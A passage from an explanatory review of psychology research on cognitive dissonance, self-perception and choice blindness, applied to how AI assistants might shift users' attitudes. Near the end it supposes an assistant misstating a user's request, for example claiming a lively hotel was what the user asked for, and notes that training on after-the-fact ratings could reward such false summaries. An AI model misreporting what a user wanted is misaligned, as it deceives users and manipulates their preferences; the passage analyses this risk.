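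Most laboratories asked the students for their opinions at least a week beforehand, among questions on other topics. In the experiment itself, students read that a university committee was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees and was gathering arguments on both sides. (Two laboratories used a different unpopular policy, harder exams in one case and 6 a.m. classes in the other.) Chance then decided what each student did:

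- In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was completely voluntary. Students agreed aloud, signed a form, and spent up to five minutes writing arguments for the fee rise.
- In the low-choice group, the experimenter told them to begin, and they wrote the same kind of arguments.
- In the neutral group, students were as free to refuse as in the high-choice group, but they suggested other topics for a future committee to investigate.

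Everyone then rated their agreement with the fee rise from 1 to 9, and later answered questions about how free they had felt to refuse and how they had felt while writing.

| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Change in attitude | Uncomfortable (1–5) | Conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay against own view, high choice | 6.50 | 1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Essay against own view, low choice | 4.44 | 0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
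| Neutral essay, high choice | 6.91 | 0.47 | 1.87 | 1.89 |

Students who heard that they could refuse felt freer, but their attitudes changed no more than those of students who were told to write. The effect of choice was d = 0.017 (95% CI −0.07 to 0.11), and even the top of that range is far below the averages from the older studies. However, the essay's content did affect attitudes. Students who argued for the fee rise under high choice moved 0.53 points further than those who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.31).

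The essay writers' ratings rose from about 1.6 to about 2.6 on the 9-point scale, so they still strongly opposed the idea. Ratings in the neutral group, whose members had not argued for the idea, rose nearly half as much. Students who start near the bottom of a scale have more room to go up than down, so some of the rise probably had nothing to do with writing the essays.

The figures for attitude change come from 2,724 students. Vaidis and colleagues left out students who had guessed the purpose of the study, did not expect to be at the same university the next year, or had no earlier rating to compare. They also dropped one laboratory where more than a quarter of the students had refused to write the essay or had a disrupted session.

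The main analysis included students who refused to write or who argued for their own side. Earlier researchers usually excluded such people, who could make up a fifth of a group. Excluding them can create a false effect, because people with the strongest opinions are the most likely to refuse and the hardest to persuade. Applying the traditional exclusions removed 11% of the high-choice group and 6% of the low-choice group, but the effect of choice rose only to d = 0.048, still too small to distinguish from zero. A four-question measure of attitude gave the same pattern, and results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

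The table also shows more discomfort and conflict in the two groups that wrote against their own views, as Festinger would have expected. But the discomfort does not seem to have caused the change in attitudes. If it had, the gap in attitudes between the high-choice and neutral groups should shrink when researchers compare students who felt equally uncomfortable. Before any adjustment, the high-choice group ended up 0.46 points more favourable to the fee rise than the neutral group. The gap grew to 0.51 points after adjusting for discomfort and to 0.63 after adjusting for conflict. Within the high-choice group, the students who felt worst were the least favourable to the rise afterwards.

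The largest experiment on dissonance found that students felt discomfort and changed their attitudes, but it found no sign that the discomfort led to the change. It may have missed such an effect because students described their feelings only after rating the policy, when those who had changed their minds might already have felt better. Students who hated the fee rise most may also have found the essay most unpleasant and been the hardest to persuade, which would hide an effect of discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues urge caution because they had not designed the study to test the role of feelings. Students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments, which requires no discomfort.

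### Was the low-choice group free enough?

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the low-choice students did not lack choice. Their average of 4.44 is close to the midpoint of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance and change their attitudes to relieve it. The experiment would then have compared two groups that both had a choice, which would explain why their attitudes moved equally far, and further than the neutral group's.

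In reply, Sleegers and colleagues collected 61 studies that reported how free people had felt. They agreed that their own low-choice group had felt freer than most such groups. But in nine of the studies, the low-choice group had felt even freer, and the researchers who ran those studies had taken their results to support the theory.

In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the replication data by how free each student reported feeling, instead of by which instructions the student had received. Among students who had written against their own views, only those who felt free had moved towards the position they defended. They also suggest that the old instructions may no longer work as they once did, because consent forms now stress that participation is voluntary and people are used to nominal choices such as accepting cookies on a website.

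The difficulty with this reanalysis is that students were not assigned to feel more or less free. As Sleegers and colleagues point out, a student who detests the fee rise may feel less free while arguing for it and also be less likely to change their opinion. A student who generally feels in control of life might report more freedom and also be readier to change an opinion. In the neutral group, students who felt freer changed less, and it is unclear how the theory would explain this.

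The two criticisms are also hard to combine. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones's criticism assumes a threshold, where moderate freedom is enough for attitudes to change and any more makes little difference. Pauer, Linne and Erb found that attitudes changed more as felt freedom increased. If that relationship were causal, the two-point difference in felt freedom the experimenters created should have produced some difference in attitudes, but it produced almost none. A threshold does not fully explain the result either. Ratings in the low-choice group had a standard deviation of 2.78, so many of those students must have felt they had very little choice. If there were a threshold, those students should have changed less and lowered the group's average.

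Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also suggested that because the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, students might have blamed their discomfort on their masks, as Zanna and Cooper's participants blamed it on the pill. But that should have wiped out the effect of the essay too. The critics also thought a short filler task at the start might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, such as washing dishes, so if a filler task can remove the effect, dissonance would hardly ever occur in daily life.

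Sleegers and colleagues say that they did not set out to disprove the theory and have not disproved it. They tested one procedure, which varied choice but not payment, so their results don't change how well supported the contrast between $1 and $20 is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* quotes Sleegers as saying that the effect of the essay tends to support Festinger's core idea. Festinger's theory centred on inconsistency, and later researchers, beginning with Jack Brehm and Arthur Cohen in 1962, made choice a requirement. The replication is therefore strong evidence against the later version of the theory and weak evidence for the original.

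### Filling in the gaps

A larger worry is that the theory can accommodate almost any result. If attitudes don't change, perhaps people trivialised the matter, blamed something else for their discomfort, or relieved it in a way nobody measured. Sleegers and colleagues warn that this could make the theory impossible to refute. To avoid this, its supporters would have to predict how people will relieve their discomfort, and when.

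Matyas and colleagues had to make such decisions to run the theory as a computer simulation. They built simulated participants from a language model, Google's Gemma 2, and gave one version steps based on Festinger's theory. The program sums up the participant's situation, lists three attitudes and three beliefs that bear on it, and checks for conflicts. If a conflict seems important enough, the program generates three ways to resolve it by changing a belief, an attitude or a plan. It picks the most plausible one, given how easy it would be and what the participant is like, and stores the result in the participant's memory.

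Another version followed Bem's theory. A third followed Elliot Aronson's, in which a conflict matters only if it threatens people's view of themselves as moral or competent. All three reproduced the classic result of the boring-task experiment, as well as results from two others, one in which people choose between items and one in which they expect to suffer. A participant built from the same language model without any of these steps did not change its attitudes.

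The researchers had to adjust the simulations by hand to get stable results. In early runs, every participant waited in the same café before coming to the laboratory, but the café was so unsuitable for some characters that it caused dissonance of its own. The researchers then let each character start somewhere suitable, such as home or work. They also had to decide whether attitudes are stored in memory or made up on the spot, a question the psychologists had never settled.

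The researchers adjusted the programs until they matched known results, and rival theories all matched those results, so the match is weak evidence for which theory is true of people. The list of adjustments is more useful. If a simulation needs a suitable waiting place to produce the effect, then a prediction about someone using an assistant on a crowded train is much less certain than the textbook version of the theory suggests.

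### Conscripts, fraternities and prophecies

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes act against their wishes for months, with far more hardship than writing a five-minute essay involves. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a preprint commentary on the replication, reviews evidence from such cases. In studies of military conscription, people who had to serve did not come to justify it the way induced compliance would predict. Fraternities with harsher initiations did not show greater solidarity. New archival work on prophetic movements, including the one in *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book by Festinger and two colleagues, suggests that such groups do not tend to survive a failed prophecy.

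These cases don't count equally against the theory. The state made conscripts serve, so someone who thinks choice is essential would not expect their attitudes to change. Their case is more of a problem for the broader view that inconsistency is enough to change attitudes. Fraternity members usually join voluntarily and can leave, so hazing is a better test of the version that requires choice. But solidarity within a group is not the same as each member's attitude to what they went through.

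Dissonance researchers can also use other procedures. Buttlar and colleagues recommend work on the "meat paradox", the conflict Paul feels over his steak, which has passed a registered replication. They also recommend studies of induced hypocrisy, in which people publicly recommend something, such as saving water, and then recall times when they failed to do it. These may turn out to be better evidence for the theory, but they are further from the hotel case, because the inconsistency comes from the person's own habits and not from something they have just done at another's suggestion.

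### What the theory predicts for people using AI

If choice matters, attitudes should change most when users feel that they decided to follow the assistant's advice. Suppose the assistant recommends the lively hotel to a user who wants quiet, adds "it's entirely up to you", and the user confirms the booking. The user has acted against their own wish and has no excuse. If the assistant books the hotel unasked, the user can blame the assistant, and their dislike of noise can stay the same. A confirmation button, which designers add to keep users in control, would then make users more likely to come to favor whatever they confirmed.

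The replication gives little support to that prediction. If inconsistency alone is enough to change attitudes, it should not matter whether the user felt free. The attitudes of an employee whose company requires them to send an assistant's drafts would move towards the drafts about as far as those of someone who chose to use the assistant. Users would still have to do something themselves. The students in the replication wrote their own arguments, while the hotel user may only have failed to cancel. Whether or not feeling free matters, an assistant that acts alone should change attitudes less than one that gets the user to act.

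An AI system also makes it unusually easy to relieve the inconsistency in another way, by denying responsibility. A student who has written an essay can't easily say that someone else wrote it, but a user who sends a message drafted by an assistant can. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who said "it wasn't me" denied responsibility for the words instead of coming to agree with them. If many users do the same, dissonance will change fewer attitudes than if they had written the words themselves, even if they feel just as uncomfortable.

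The theory applies mainly to users who already have a view. Someone who typed "quiet" without thinking has little inconsistency to relieve, so if their attitude changes, another explanation is more likely. A user who has hated noise for twenty years should feel the most dissonance, but may find it harder to change that attitude than to pay the cancellation fee.

A direct test could recruit people who have said they prefer quiet hotels and give them all the same explanation of why a lively one would suit them. The first group would be free to accept or reject the recommendation, the second would have to book the hotel as part of the study, and the third would have the assistant book it without asking them. If choice matters, the first group's attitudes should change the most. If inconsistency is enough, the first two groups should change equally and the third less. If only the explanation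 matters, all three should change equally. The analysis would have to include everyone in the first group, even those who turned the hotel down, for the same reason that Vaidis and colleagues kept the students who refused to write.

Such a test would need about 165 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as that of the essay, d = 0.31. If the effect of choice is only d = 0.11, the top of the range in the replication, the test would need about 1,300 people in each group.

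## The view that people infer their attitudes from what they seem to have done

In the 39-laboratory replication, students who argued for higher fees came to oppose them a little less, but discomfort did not seem to be the reason. Bem's self-perception theory (1967) explains attitude change without discomfort. It proposes that when the inner signs of an attitude are weak or hard to read, people infer the attitude that would explain what they did in the circumstances.

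The theory can explain why people who were paid $1 to praise a dull task liked it more than people who were paid $20. An observer who heard the praise and knew about the $20 would attribute the praise to the money. The same praise for $1 would suggest that the speaker meant it. If people reason about themselves as an observer would, the $1 group should conclude that they had quite enjoyed the task.

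Choice matters in this theory for a similar reason. Someone who writes an essay they were free to refuse may well agree with some of it, whereas an essay written on orders is little evidence of what its author thinks. The replication found no effect of choice, which counts against both self-perception and the later version of dissonance. Bem could reply that students already know what they think of higher fees, so they don't need to infer it from their behaviour. That would explain why choice made no difference, but not why writing the essay affected their attitudes.

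### Telling the theories apart

Zanna and Cooper's pill study favours dissonance theory, because people who could blame a pill for feeling tense changed their attitudes less. But this finding may apply only to behaviour that clashes with a person's attitude, if Fazio and colleagues were right in *Dissonance and self-perception* that the two theories apply to different kinds of behaviour.

Dissonance theory and self-perception theory also seem to make different predictions about reminding people of their original attitude (Greenwald, 1975). If dissonance causes the change, a reminder should increase it by making the conflict harder to ignore. If people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, a reminder should reduce the change, because a clear inner cue lets them rely less on what they did. A booking app could try this by displaying the user's request for "quiet, near the venue" above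 the rating question. However, a reminder might also make the old attitude harder to give up, so a dissonance theorist could expect less change too. Greenwald argued that no experiment of this sort could decide between the theories.

### Swapping the choice

In the older experiments, people really did the thing they later came to approve of, so inference from behaviour, discomfort and newly invented arguments could all have contributed to their approval. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to change what people believe they chose without changing what they chose.

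*Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) describes the first version, which used photographs. A researcher held up two pictures of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researcher laid both pictures face down, then handed over the chosen one, or sometimes used a card trick to hand over the other. The participant then explained why they had chosen that face. Most people did not notice the swap, and they gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

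The explanations are confabulations, sincerely given reasons that did not cause the choice. Ordinarily, nobody can check whether a person's reasons are the real ones, but after a swap researchers know that they can't have produced the choice, because the person chose the other picture.

Choice blindness tests self-perception better than essay writing does. A student who writes an essay arguing for higher fees knows that the opinion is not their own, and may feel uncomfortable or guess what the researcher wants. Someone who accepts a swapped answer believes they gave it, so they should see no conflict to resolve. If their attitude then moves towards that answer, they may have inferred the new attitude from what they seem to have done.

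False records can also affect beliefs about events. Stille and colleagues showed 54 people a film of a kidnapping and secretly altered three of each person's answers about it, such as whether the older kidnapper wore glasses. Most people missed at least some of the changes and defended the false answers. Most of those people later gave descriptions of the film that matched the altered answers, while few people in the control condition changed their account.

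People notice some swaps much more easily. In another experiment that Stille and colleagues review, researchers altered people's answers about times they had broken social norms, and people accepted only 10% of the false answers. In another, which used identity line-ups after a mock crime, people accepted 6% of the swaps or none.

### Altered answers before three elections

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, applied the trick to political opinions near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. They analysed results from 160 people they had approached in Malmö and Lund. Each person marked their voting intention on a 100 mm line running from one coalition to the other, then rated their agreement with 12 policies that divided the coalitions, such as higher petrol taxes.

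While 113 of these people were filling in the form, the experimenter secretly prepared a slip with answers that favoured the other coalition. The slip had glue on the back, and the experimenter stuck it over the real answers while laying a notebook on the form. The experimenter then asked the person to explain some of the answers, and together they added up the answers to see which coalition they supported. Finally, the person marked their voting intention again. The other 47 people went through the same steps with their real answers.

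People corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, usually saying that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person suspected a trick. Almost all of the group (92%) accepted a total that put them in the opposite political camp. Voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false total, compared with 1.7 mm towards the true total in the control group.

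Hall and colleagues say that 48% of people were open to changing sides, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. About a third of the group changed category. 10% switched from one coalition to the other, 19% went from a definite choice to undecided, and 6% went from undecided to a definite choice. The researchers revealed the trick at the end of the session, so the study can't show whether the new intentions would have lasted until people voted.

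Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried something similar before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Trained magicians approached people in Buenos Aires, and 56 took part. Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they discussed, and none of them switched candidates. At the Swedish rate of one in ten, five or six would have switched. Some said they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, and others said the questions had missed what they cared about. Rieznik and colleagues counted only changes of candidate, so they could have missed smaller shifts like most of those in Sweden.

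They also ran an online version, which 3,106 people finished. The website showed people four of their answers again, and in the treatment group it had moved two of them just across the midpoint. People did not correct 55% of the altered answers. The website then told people that an algorithm had found them closer to the candidate they opposed. In the treatment group 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a weaker test of self-perception than the Swedish one, because people had to trust an algorithm instead of counting up their own answers.

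People also rated their confidence in each answer the website showed them. Their ratings averaged 74 out of 100 for altered answers they let stand and 80 for unaltered answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. Some people may also have noticed something odd but not bothered to object. In either case, the original attitude had probably not disappeared when they accepted the false answer.

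In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked people before the 2016 election to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as experience and diplomacy, then moved many of the ratings towards the middle. In New York, people corrected only 12% of the altered ratings they discussed, and 94% went on to explain why they were so open-minded. But afterwards they saw as large a gap in competence between the candidates as the control group did.

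In these studies, people often accepted false answers on particular points, but this changed their overall choice only in Sweden. Bem could say that people have stronger inner cues about which side they are on than about any one policy. But the Swedish voters who had made up their minds were also sure of their side, averaging 37 out of 50 for certainty. To explain why the Swedes changed their choice and the Argentines did not, the theory would need a way to measure the strength of inner cues beforehand.

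### A week later

None of the election studies asked people to rate the altered statements again. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, did this in two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. People used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements, for example that the state should take control of schools back from local councils. The tablet then displayed four of their answers again, two of which it had moved well into the opposite half of the scale. Chance decided which answers it altered and which group each person joined:

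- In the acknowledge group, people read each statement aloud and said how far they agreed with it, according to the mark on the screen.
- In the give-reasons group, they did the same and then explained why they held that view.

Both groups could change any answer that looked wrong. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more about a week later. The researchers revealed the trick only after the last rating.

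People corrected about half of the altered answers. The table combines the two experiments and shows roughly how far ratings moved towards the false answer, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Altered answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, acknowledge group | 3 | 2 |
| Corrected, give-reasons group | 4 | 2 |
| Accepted, acknowledge group | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted, give-reasons group | 30 | 20 |

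Ratings of unaltered statements barely changed. A week later, with no reminder of the false answers, people were still on the opposite side of the scale from where they had started for more than 40% of those they had accepted.

The table exaggerates the effect of a false record on people in general, because the rows for accepted answers leave out everyone who noticed the change. Those who accepted a false answer had been less confident of their original one, and perhaps their views would have drifted anyway, although Strandberg and colleagues found that confidence did not predict the size of the shift. Since the altered statements were chosen at random, the fairest comparison is between all altered and all unaltered statements. On this comparison, the shift was 12 or 13 points at first. A week later it was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

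The evidence on giving reasons has a similar weakness. In both experiments, people asked for reasons corrected about 10 percentage points more of the altered answers, although this could be chance. If the request helped some people notice the changes, those who still accepted them may have had especially weak opinions. When the researchers counted all altered answers, corrected or not, asking for reasons added only about 3 points to the shift, too little to distinguish from zero. Asking for reasons may help some people catch the error while committing others to it more deeply.

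Strandberg and colleagues suggest that giving reasons increases the shift because it provides a second piece of evidence about oneself. People in the acknowledge group saw a mark that seemed to be theirs, while people in the give-reasons group also heard themselves defend it. People who gave reasons may also have found their own arguments convincing, as the students who wrote essays for higher fees may have done. How long they spoke didn't seem to matter, though. In the second experiment, people in the give-reasons group spoke for between 36 and 255 seconds, and among those who accepted a false answer, the longer speakers did not shift more.

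Among people who corrected the false answer, those who took longer to do so moved further towards it. The researchers had the impression that these people often began to argue for the false position before they realised it was wrong. The link may not be causal, since people with weaker views may have both taken longer and been easier to sway.

People may also have been trying to repeat their earlier answer, using the last mark they remembered. For accepted answers, the immediate shift was about half the distance that the tablet had moved the mark. Strandberg and colleagues note that one would expect this if people gave equal weight to their memories of the real answer and the false one. A survey can't easily distinguish remembering the wrong answer from adopting a new attitude.

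### Judging AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested choice blindness in the kind of task developers use to train AI assistants. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each. After half of these choices, Wu showed them a single response, told them it was the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. Four of these ten times, each person was shown the response they had rejected.

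Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, close to the 87% that people missed in the original experiment with photographs. One person had chosen a response that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the response on the screen. Another 34.5% described the response the person had really chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. In the remaining 9%, the person pointed out the swap. Many people may have been writing from memory without reading the page closely. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. The 91% of swaps that people didn't point out therefore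 include some that they noticed.

The study has a single author and a small sample, and language models did most of the coding of the justifications. The participants had no personal stake in the responses and had never seen them before, so their inner cues were probably weak, which is when Bem's theory predicts the most influence. But Wu did not ask participants to compare the responses again later, so the experiment shows that they would defend a response they had rejected, not that they came to prefer it. The swap also came after they had chosen, so it would not by itself put a wrong choice into an assistant's training data.

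### When an assistant misstates what the user wanted

These experiments suggest that an assistant could change what a user wants by misstating what they asked for or chose. Suppose the assistant books the lively hotel and writes, "As you asked, I found somewhere central with plenty going on." If the user doesn't remember the request clearly, they may accept this and conclude that they like such places. If the assistant then asks what they enjoy about lively hotels, it gives them the same task that the give-reasons group had.

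The assistant need not intend any of this. It might summarise a long conversation badly, or save a note that the user likes lively hotels just because it booked one for them. Training on ratings given after the fact could also favour false summaries if they raised those ratings.

A false record also removes the user's excuse. When an assistant openly acts on its own, the user's behaviour is little evidence of their attitude, because all they did was not cancel. They can also blame the assistant, as the users who said "it wasn't me" did. If the assistant convinces them that the lively hotel was their own idea, the booking looks like evidence of what they like, and they have nobody else to blame.

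The risk should be greatest for preferences the user has barely thought about. Someone who has hated noisy hotels for twenty years will probably object to the summary, much as people rejected false accounts of their past behaviour. General interest in a subject may offer less protection. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues (2018), people who were more involved in politics were no better at catching altered answers, but people who scored higher on a short test of analytical reasoning were better at it.

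In the choice blindness experiments described here, a researcher, a tablet or a website supplied the false record. None tested a conversational assistant that misstated what the user had wanted. An assistant might be less convincing. In the American study, people corrected 41% of the altered answers online but only 12% of those they discussed in person. Strandberg and colleagues (2020) suggest that people can more easily believe that software made an error than that a survey form changed by itself, though the two versions also differed in other ways. Users can also often scroll back to their original request, while participants in the experiments could not see their original answers.

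Strandberg and colleagues (2018) exposed people to each false answer only once, but an assistant could repeat a false claim for weeks and add arguments for it. The researchers expect further arguments for the new position to move people closer to it, but they did not test this.

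## The view that only the reported attitude changes

Most of the evidence for dissonance and self-perception consists of what participants told researchers they thought after praising a dull task, writing an essay or defending a false answer. A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that anyone's attitude changed. The hotel user praised the lively hotel to a colleague, but people often tell colleagues things they don't quite believe.

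On this view, people may change their answers because they want to look consistent or have guessed what the researcher hopes to find. In some experiments, the measurement method would also show a change even if people's answers varied only by chance.

### Looking consistent and guessing the purpose

People who say one thing and then the opposite can look foolish or dishonest, so they may adjust their answers to avoid it. Psychologists call this self-presentation. It can explain why people paid $1 to praise a dull task rated it more highly than people paid $20. Anyone who has told a stranger that the task was fun and then calls it dull is admitting to a lie. The people paid $1 lacked the understandable excuse that $20 gave the others, so it was less embarrassing for them to say that the task hadn't been so bad.

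Students who are told to write an essay also have an excuse for writing it, so self-presentation predicts more change among students who could refuse. Vaidis and colleagues found no such difference, which counts against both this explanation and the later version of dissonance theory. Self-presentation seems at first to fit the choice blindness results better, because someone who sees an answer they don't recognise on their own form may defend it rather than admit confusion. But self-presentation doesn't as easily explain why participants still leaned towards the false answer a week later, when nobody reminded them of it.

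A demand effect doesn't require embarrassment, since participants may just want to be helpful. If an assistant argues for lively hotels and a survey then asks about lively hotels, the purpose is easy to guess. Some people who feel pushed may answer the other way, which would hide a real change. Researchers can bury the important question among others, ask at the end what people thought the study was about, and exclude those who guessed. Excluding them only works if people admit what they noticed. Some participants in Wu's experiment didn't mention the swapped responses until the final questionnaire, and others may have noticed but never mentioned them.

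### Change produced by arithmetic

In 1956, Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice design, in which people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about the same, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Researchers add the rise and the fall to get the "spread". For half a century, they took a positive spread as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

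Suppose a person's true attitude to one hotel is 7 out of 10 and to another is 5. Ratings vary a little, and the first time this person happens to give both hotels a 6. The researcher asks them to choose between the tied hotels, and they pick the one they really prefer. When they rate the hotels again, their ratings average 7 and 5. The chosen hotel has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, so the spread is 2 even though the person's attitude has not changed.

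People don't always pick the item they prefer. If they do so with probability q, the average spread in this example is

(7 − 5) × (q − (1 − q)) = 2(2q − 1).

If they pick the better hotel 80% of the time, the spread is 1.2. It falls to zero only if they choose at random.

Chen and Risen published this criticism in 2010 in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. They also found the problem in an experiment that used choices instead of second ratings. Four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third they had seemed to like as much. The experimenters expected the children to take the rejected sticker half the time if choosing had no effect, but the children took it only 37% of the time. Suppose a child has chosen sticker A over sticker B, and the third sticker is C. If the child's choices follow a fixed order of preference,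 that order must be ABC, ACB or CAB. B ranks above C in only one of the three, so children whose tastes never changed would take B about a third of the time.

To measure the problem directly, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh and ninth prints before the second ranking, as in Brehm's design. The others did not know they would be asked to choose until after the second ranking, so the choice could not have affected it. The spread, which is the chosen print's rise plus the rejected print's fall, was 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

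Older studies often had a control group that made no choice, but this did not solve the problem because researchers usually dropped people who chose the item they had rated lower, about a quarter of the total, while keeping everyone in the control group. When Chen and Risen analysed their data this way, they got a statistically significant effect of choosing. Excluding people who behave unexpectedly can create a false effect here for much the same reason as in the essay experiments.

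Dissonance researchers had noted that the spread is larger after a hard choice than after an easy one, as their theory predicts. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose preferences never changed and found the same pattern. Researchers learn almost nothing new about someone's preferences from an easy choice, such as one between an item the person rated 9 and one they rated 3. A hard choice produces a larger false spread because researchers learn from it which of two similarly rated items the person already preferred.

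### How much change is left

Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the false spread is always positive on average. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that this is true when the two items first receive identical ratings, as in the hotel example, but not in general. Suppose two hotels' true values are 7 and 6, but a person first rates them 8 and 6. If the person chooses the better hotel and then gives ratings that average 7 and 6, the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1, a spread of −1. Chen and Risen had assumed that two items rated a certain distance apart would, on average, be rated the same distance apart the next time, but some of that distance comes from noise, which need not recur.

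Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue that if the older results had all come from this artefact, researchers should often have found negative spreads. Since they nearly always found positive ones, choosing probably does change attitudes, unless journals rejected the negative results. The argument is reasonable, but in Chen and Risen's experiment the prints were two places apart and the false spread was still clearly positive. Experiments that remove the artefact are better evidence than this argument.

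Researchers can remove this artefact by subtracting the spread found in people who choose only after the second rating. Chen and Risen tried this again with 100 students, who made only two choices, one before the second ranking and one after it, and expected to receive the print they picked each time. In the first experiment, students made 12 choices and would receive only one of the prints. Among students choosing between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints, the spread was 1.94 for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). About half of the apparent change was therefore an artefact.

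Another way is to make sure the choice doesn't reflect what people like. In an experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, a screen flashed meaningless strings of letters for two thousandths of a second, while participants believed it was showing two holiday destinations and that they were choosing between them. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked, but not to those a computer had picked for them.

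Izuma and Murayama pooled the four suitable studies available in 2013 and found an effect of d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) found an average effect of d = 0.40 (95% CI 0.32 to 0.49) across 43 studies without the artefact, with 2,191 participants. They found no evidence that publication bias explained the effect.

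This is good evidence that the free-choice effect is not only an arithmetic artefact, but it is not conclusive. The studies averaged about 51 participants each, and the essay experiments also looked convincing until researchers ran a much larger one. The evidence also doesn't show that attitudes changed. Removing the artefact still leaves a difference in ratings, but someone who remembers choosing a print may rate it more highly just to look consistent.

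People who forget their choices should help settle this, because nobody can try to be consistent with a choice they don't remember. Earlier researchers found a spread in patients with amnesia, but they used the uncorrected design, in which a spread appears even before people choose. Izuma and Murayama therefore argue that the artefact could explain this result too.

### Tests that separate the report from the attitude

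Several kinds of test can help show whether a person's attitude has changed or only the answer they give. Each test removes a reason for giving a false answer, but if the answer stays the same, something other than a real change in attitude can usually still explain it.

The simplest test is to let people answer in private. If the user praises the lively hotel to a colleague but complains about it in an anonymous form, the praise was probably for the colleague's benefit. If they praise it in both, they may mean it, they may suspect that someone will connect the form to them, or they may want to feel consistent even when nobody is watching.

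The two answers can differ even when both are sincere. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people's preferences depended on whether researchers asked them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The colleague may make the user think about the people in the bar, while the form may make them think about sleep. The fairest comparison therefore uses the same question in both settings.

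Another test is to have someone else ask the question. Festinger and Carlsmith did a version of this in 1959, when a separate interviewer collected the ratings as part of what looked like a survey of psychology experiments. In the hotel case, a travel company could ask about noise and location a month later without mentioning the assistant. The user would have no earlier answer to be consistent with and no reason to connect the survey with the booking, though the test loses its value if people do see the connection.

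Researchers can also convince people that lying is pointless. In a procedure called the bogus pipeline, they attach participants to a machine that supposedly detects their true feelings, then ask for their attitudes. If people who had praised the hotel now say they disliked it, they were probably misreporting before. But the procedure detects only answers that people know to be false. Someone who accepted an altered answer and now sincerely misremembers their original opinion would have no lie to admit. The machine may also make people nervous enough to change a true answer.

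Indirect measures, such as reaction times, are harder to fake but predict behaviour poorly. They also don't remove the free-choice artefact, because it comes from sorting items by what people chose. A measure that detects a person's real preference will show a preference for the chosen item even if the choice had no effect. Izuma and Murayama say the same is true of brain scans. In an earlier scanning experiment that Izuma led using the corrected design, activity in a brain area linked to reward followed the same pattern as the ratings. That suggests the ratings reflected more than politeness, although the effect on them was weak.

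Costly behaviour is more convincing, because people are less likely to spend money just to keep up appearances. If the user later pays extra for a lively hotel when travelling alone, they probably want one. Many free-choice experiments lack even a small cost. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, criticise earlier work for relying on hypothetical choices, so the average of 0.40 may not apply to choices with real consequences. Behaviour can also mislead, since the user might book the lively hotel because it is the only one with rooms left, or book the quiet one to please a partner while still preferring the lively one.

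Finally, researchers can wait and measure the attitude in a different setting. A participant's wish to please a particular researcher should matter less after a month. But if the answer has gone back to what it was, the change may never have been real, or it may have been real and worn off. An immediate private measure helps to tell these apart, which is one reason to combine tests.

### Moral advice from an AI

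Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared spoken answers with individual written ones to study how people respond to AI advice. Their 165 participants judged 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five people from a runaway railway car. A control group judged the dilemmas without outside influence. The others heard answers that, on 12 of the dilemmas, went against what most people would normally say:

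- In the human group, six actors on a video call all gave the same answer, and the participant spoke third from last.
- In the AI group, a synthetic voice gave the answer.
- In the AI-with-reasons group, the voice also gave a justification of one or two sentences, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

The voice was a recording, but participants believed it came from an AI system working on its own. For each dilemma, they answered aloud and then wrote their answer on an individual form.

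Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did. The difference between those two groups was d = 0.22, which could be due to chance. Both had more influence than the AI without reasons, by d = 0.80 and d = 0.83.

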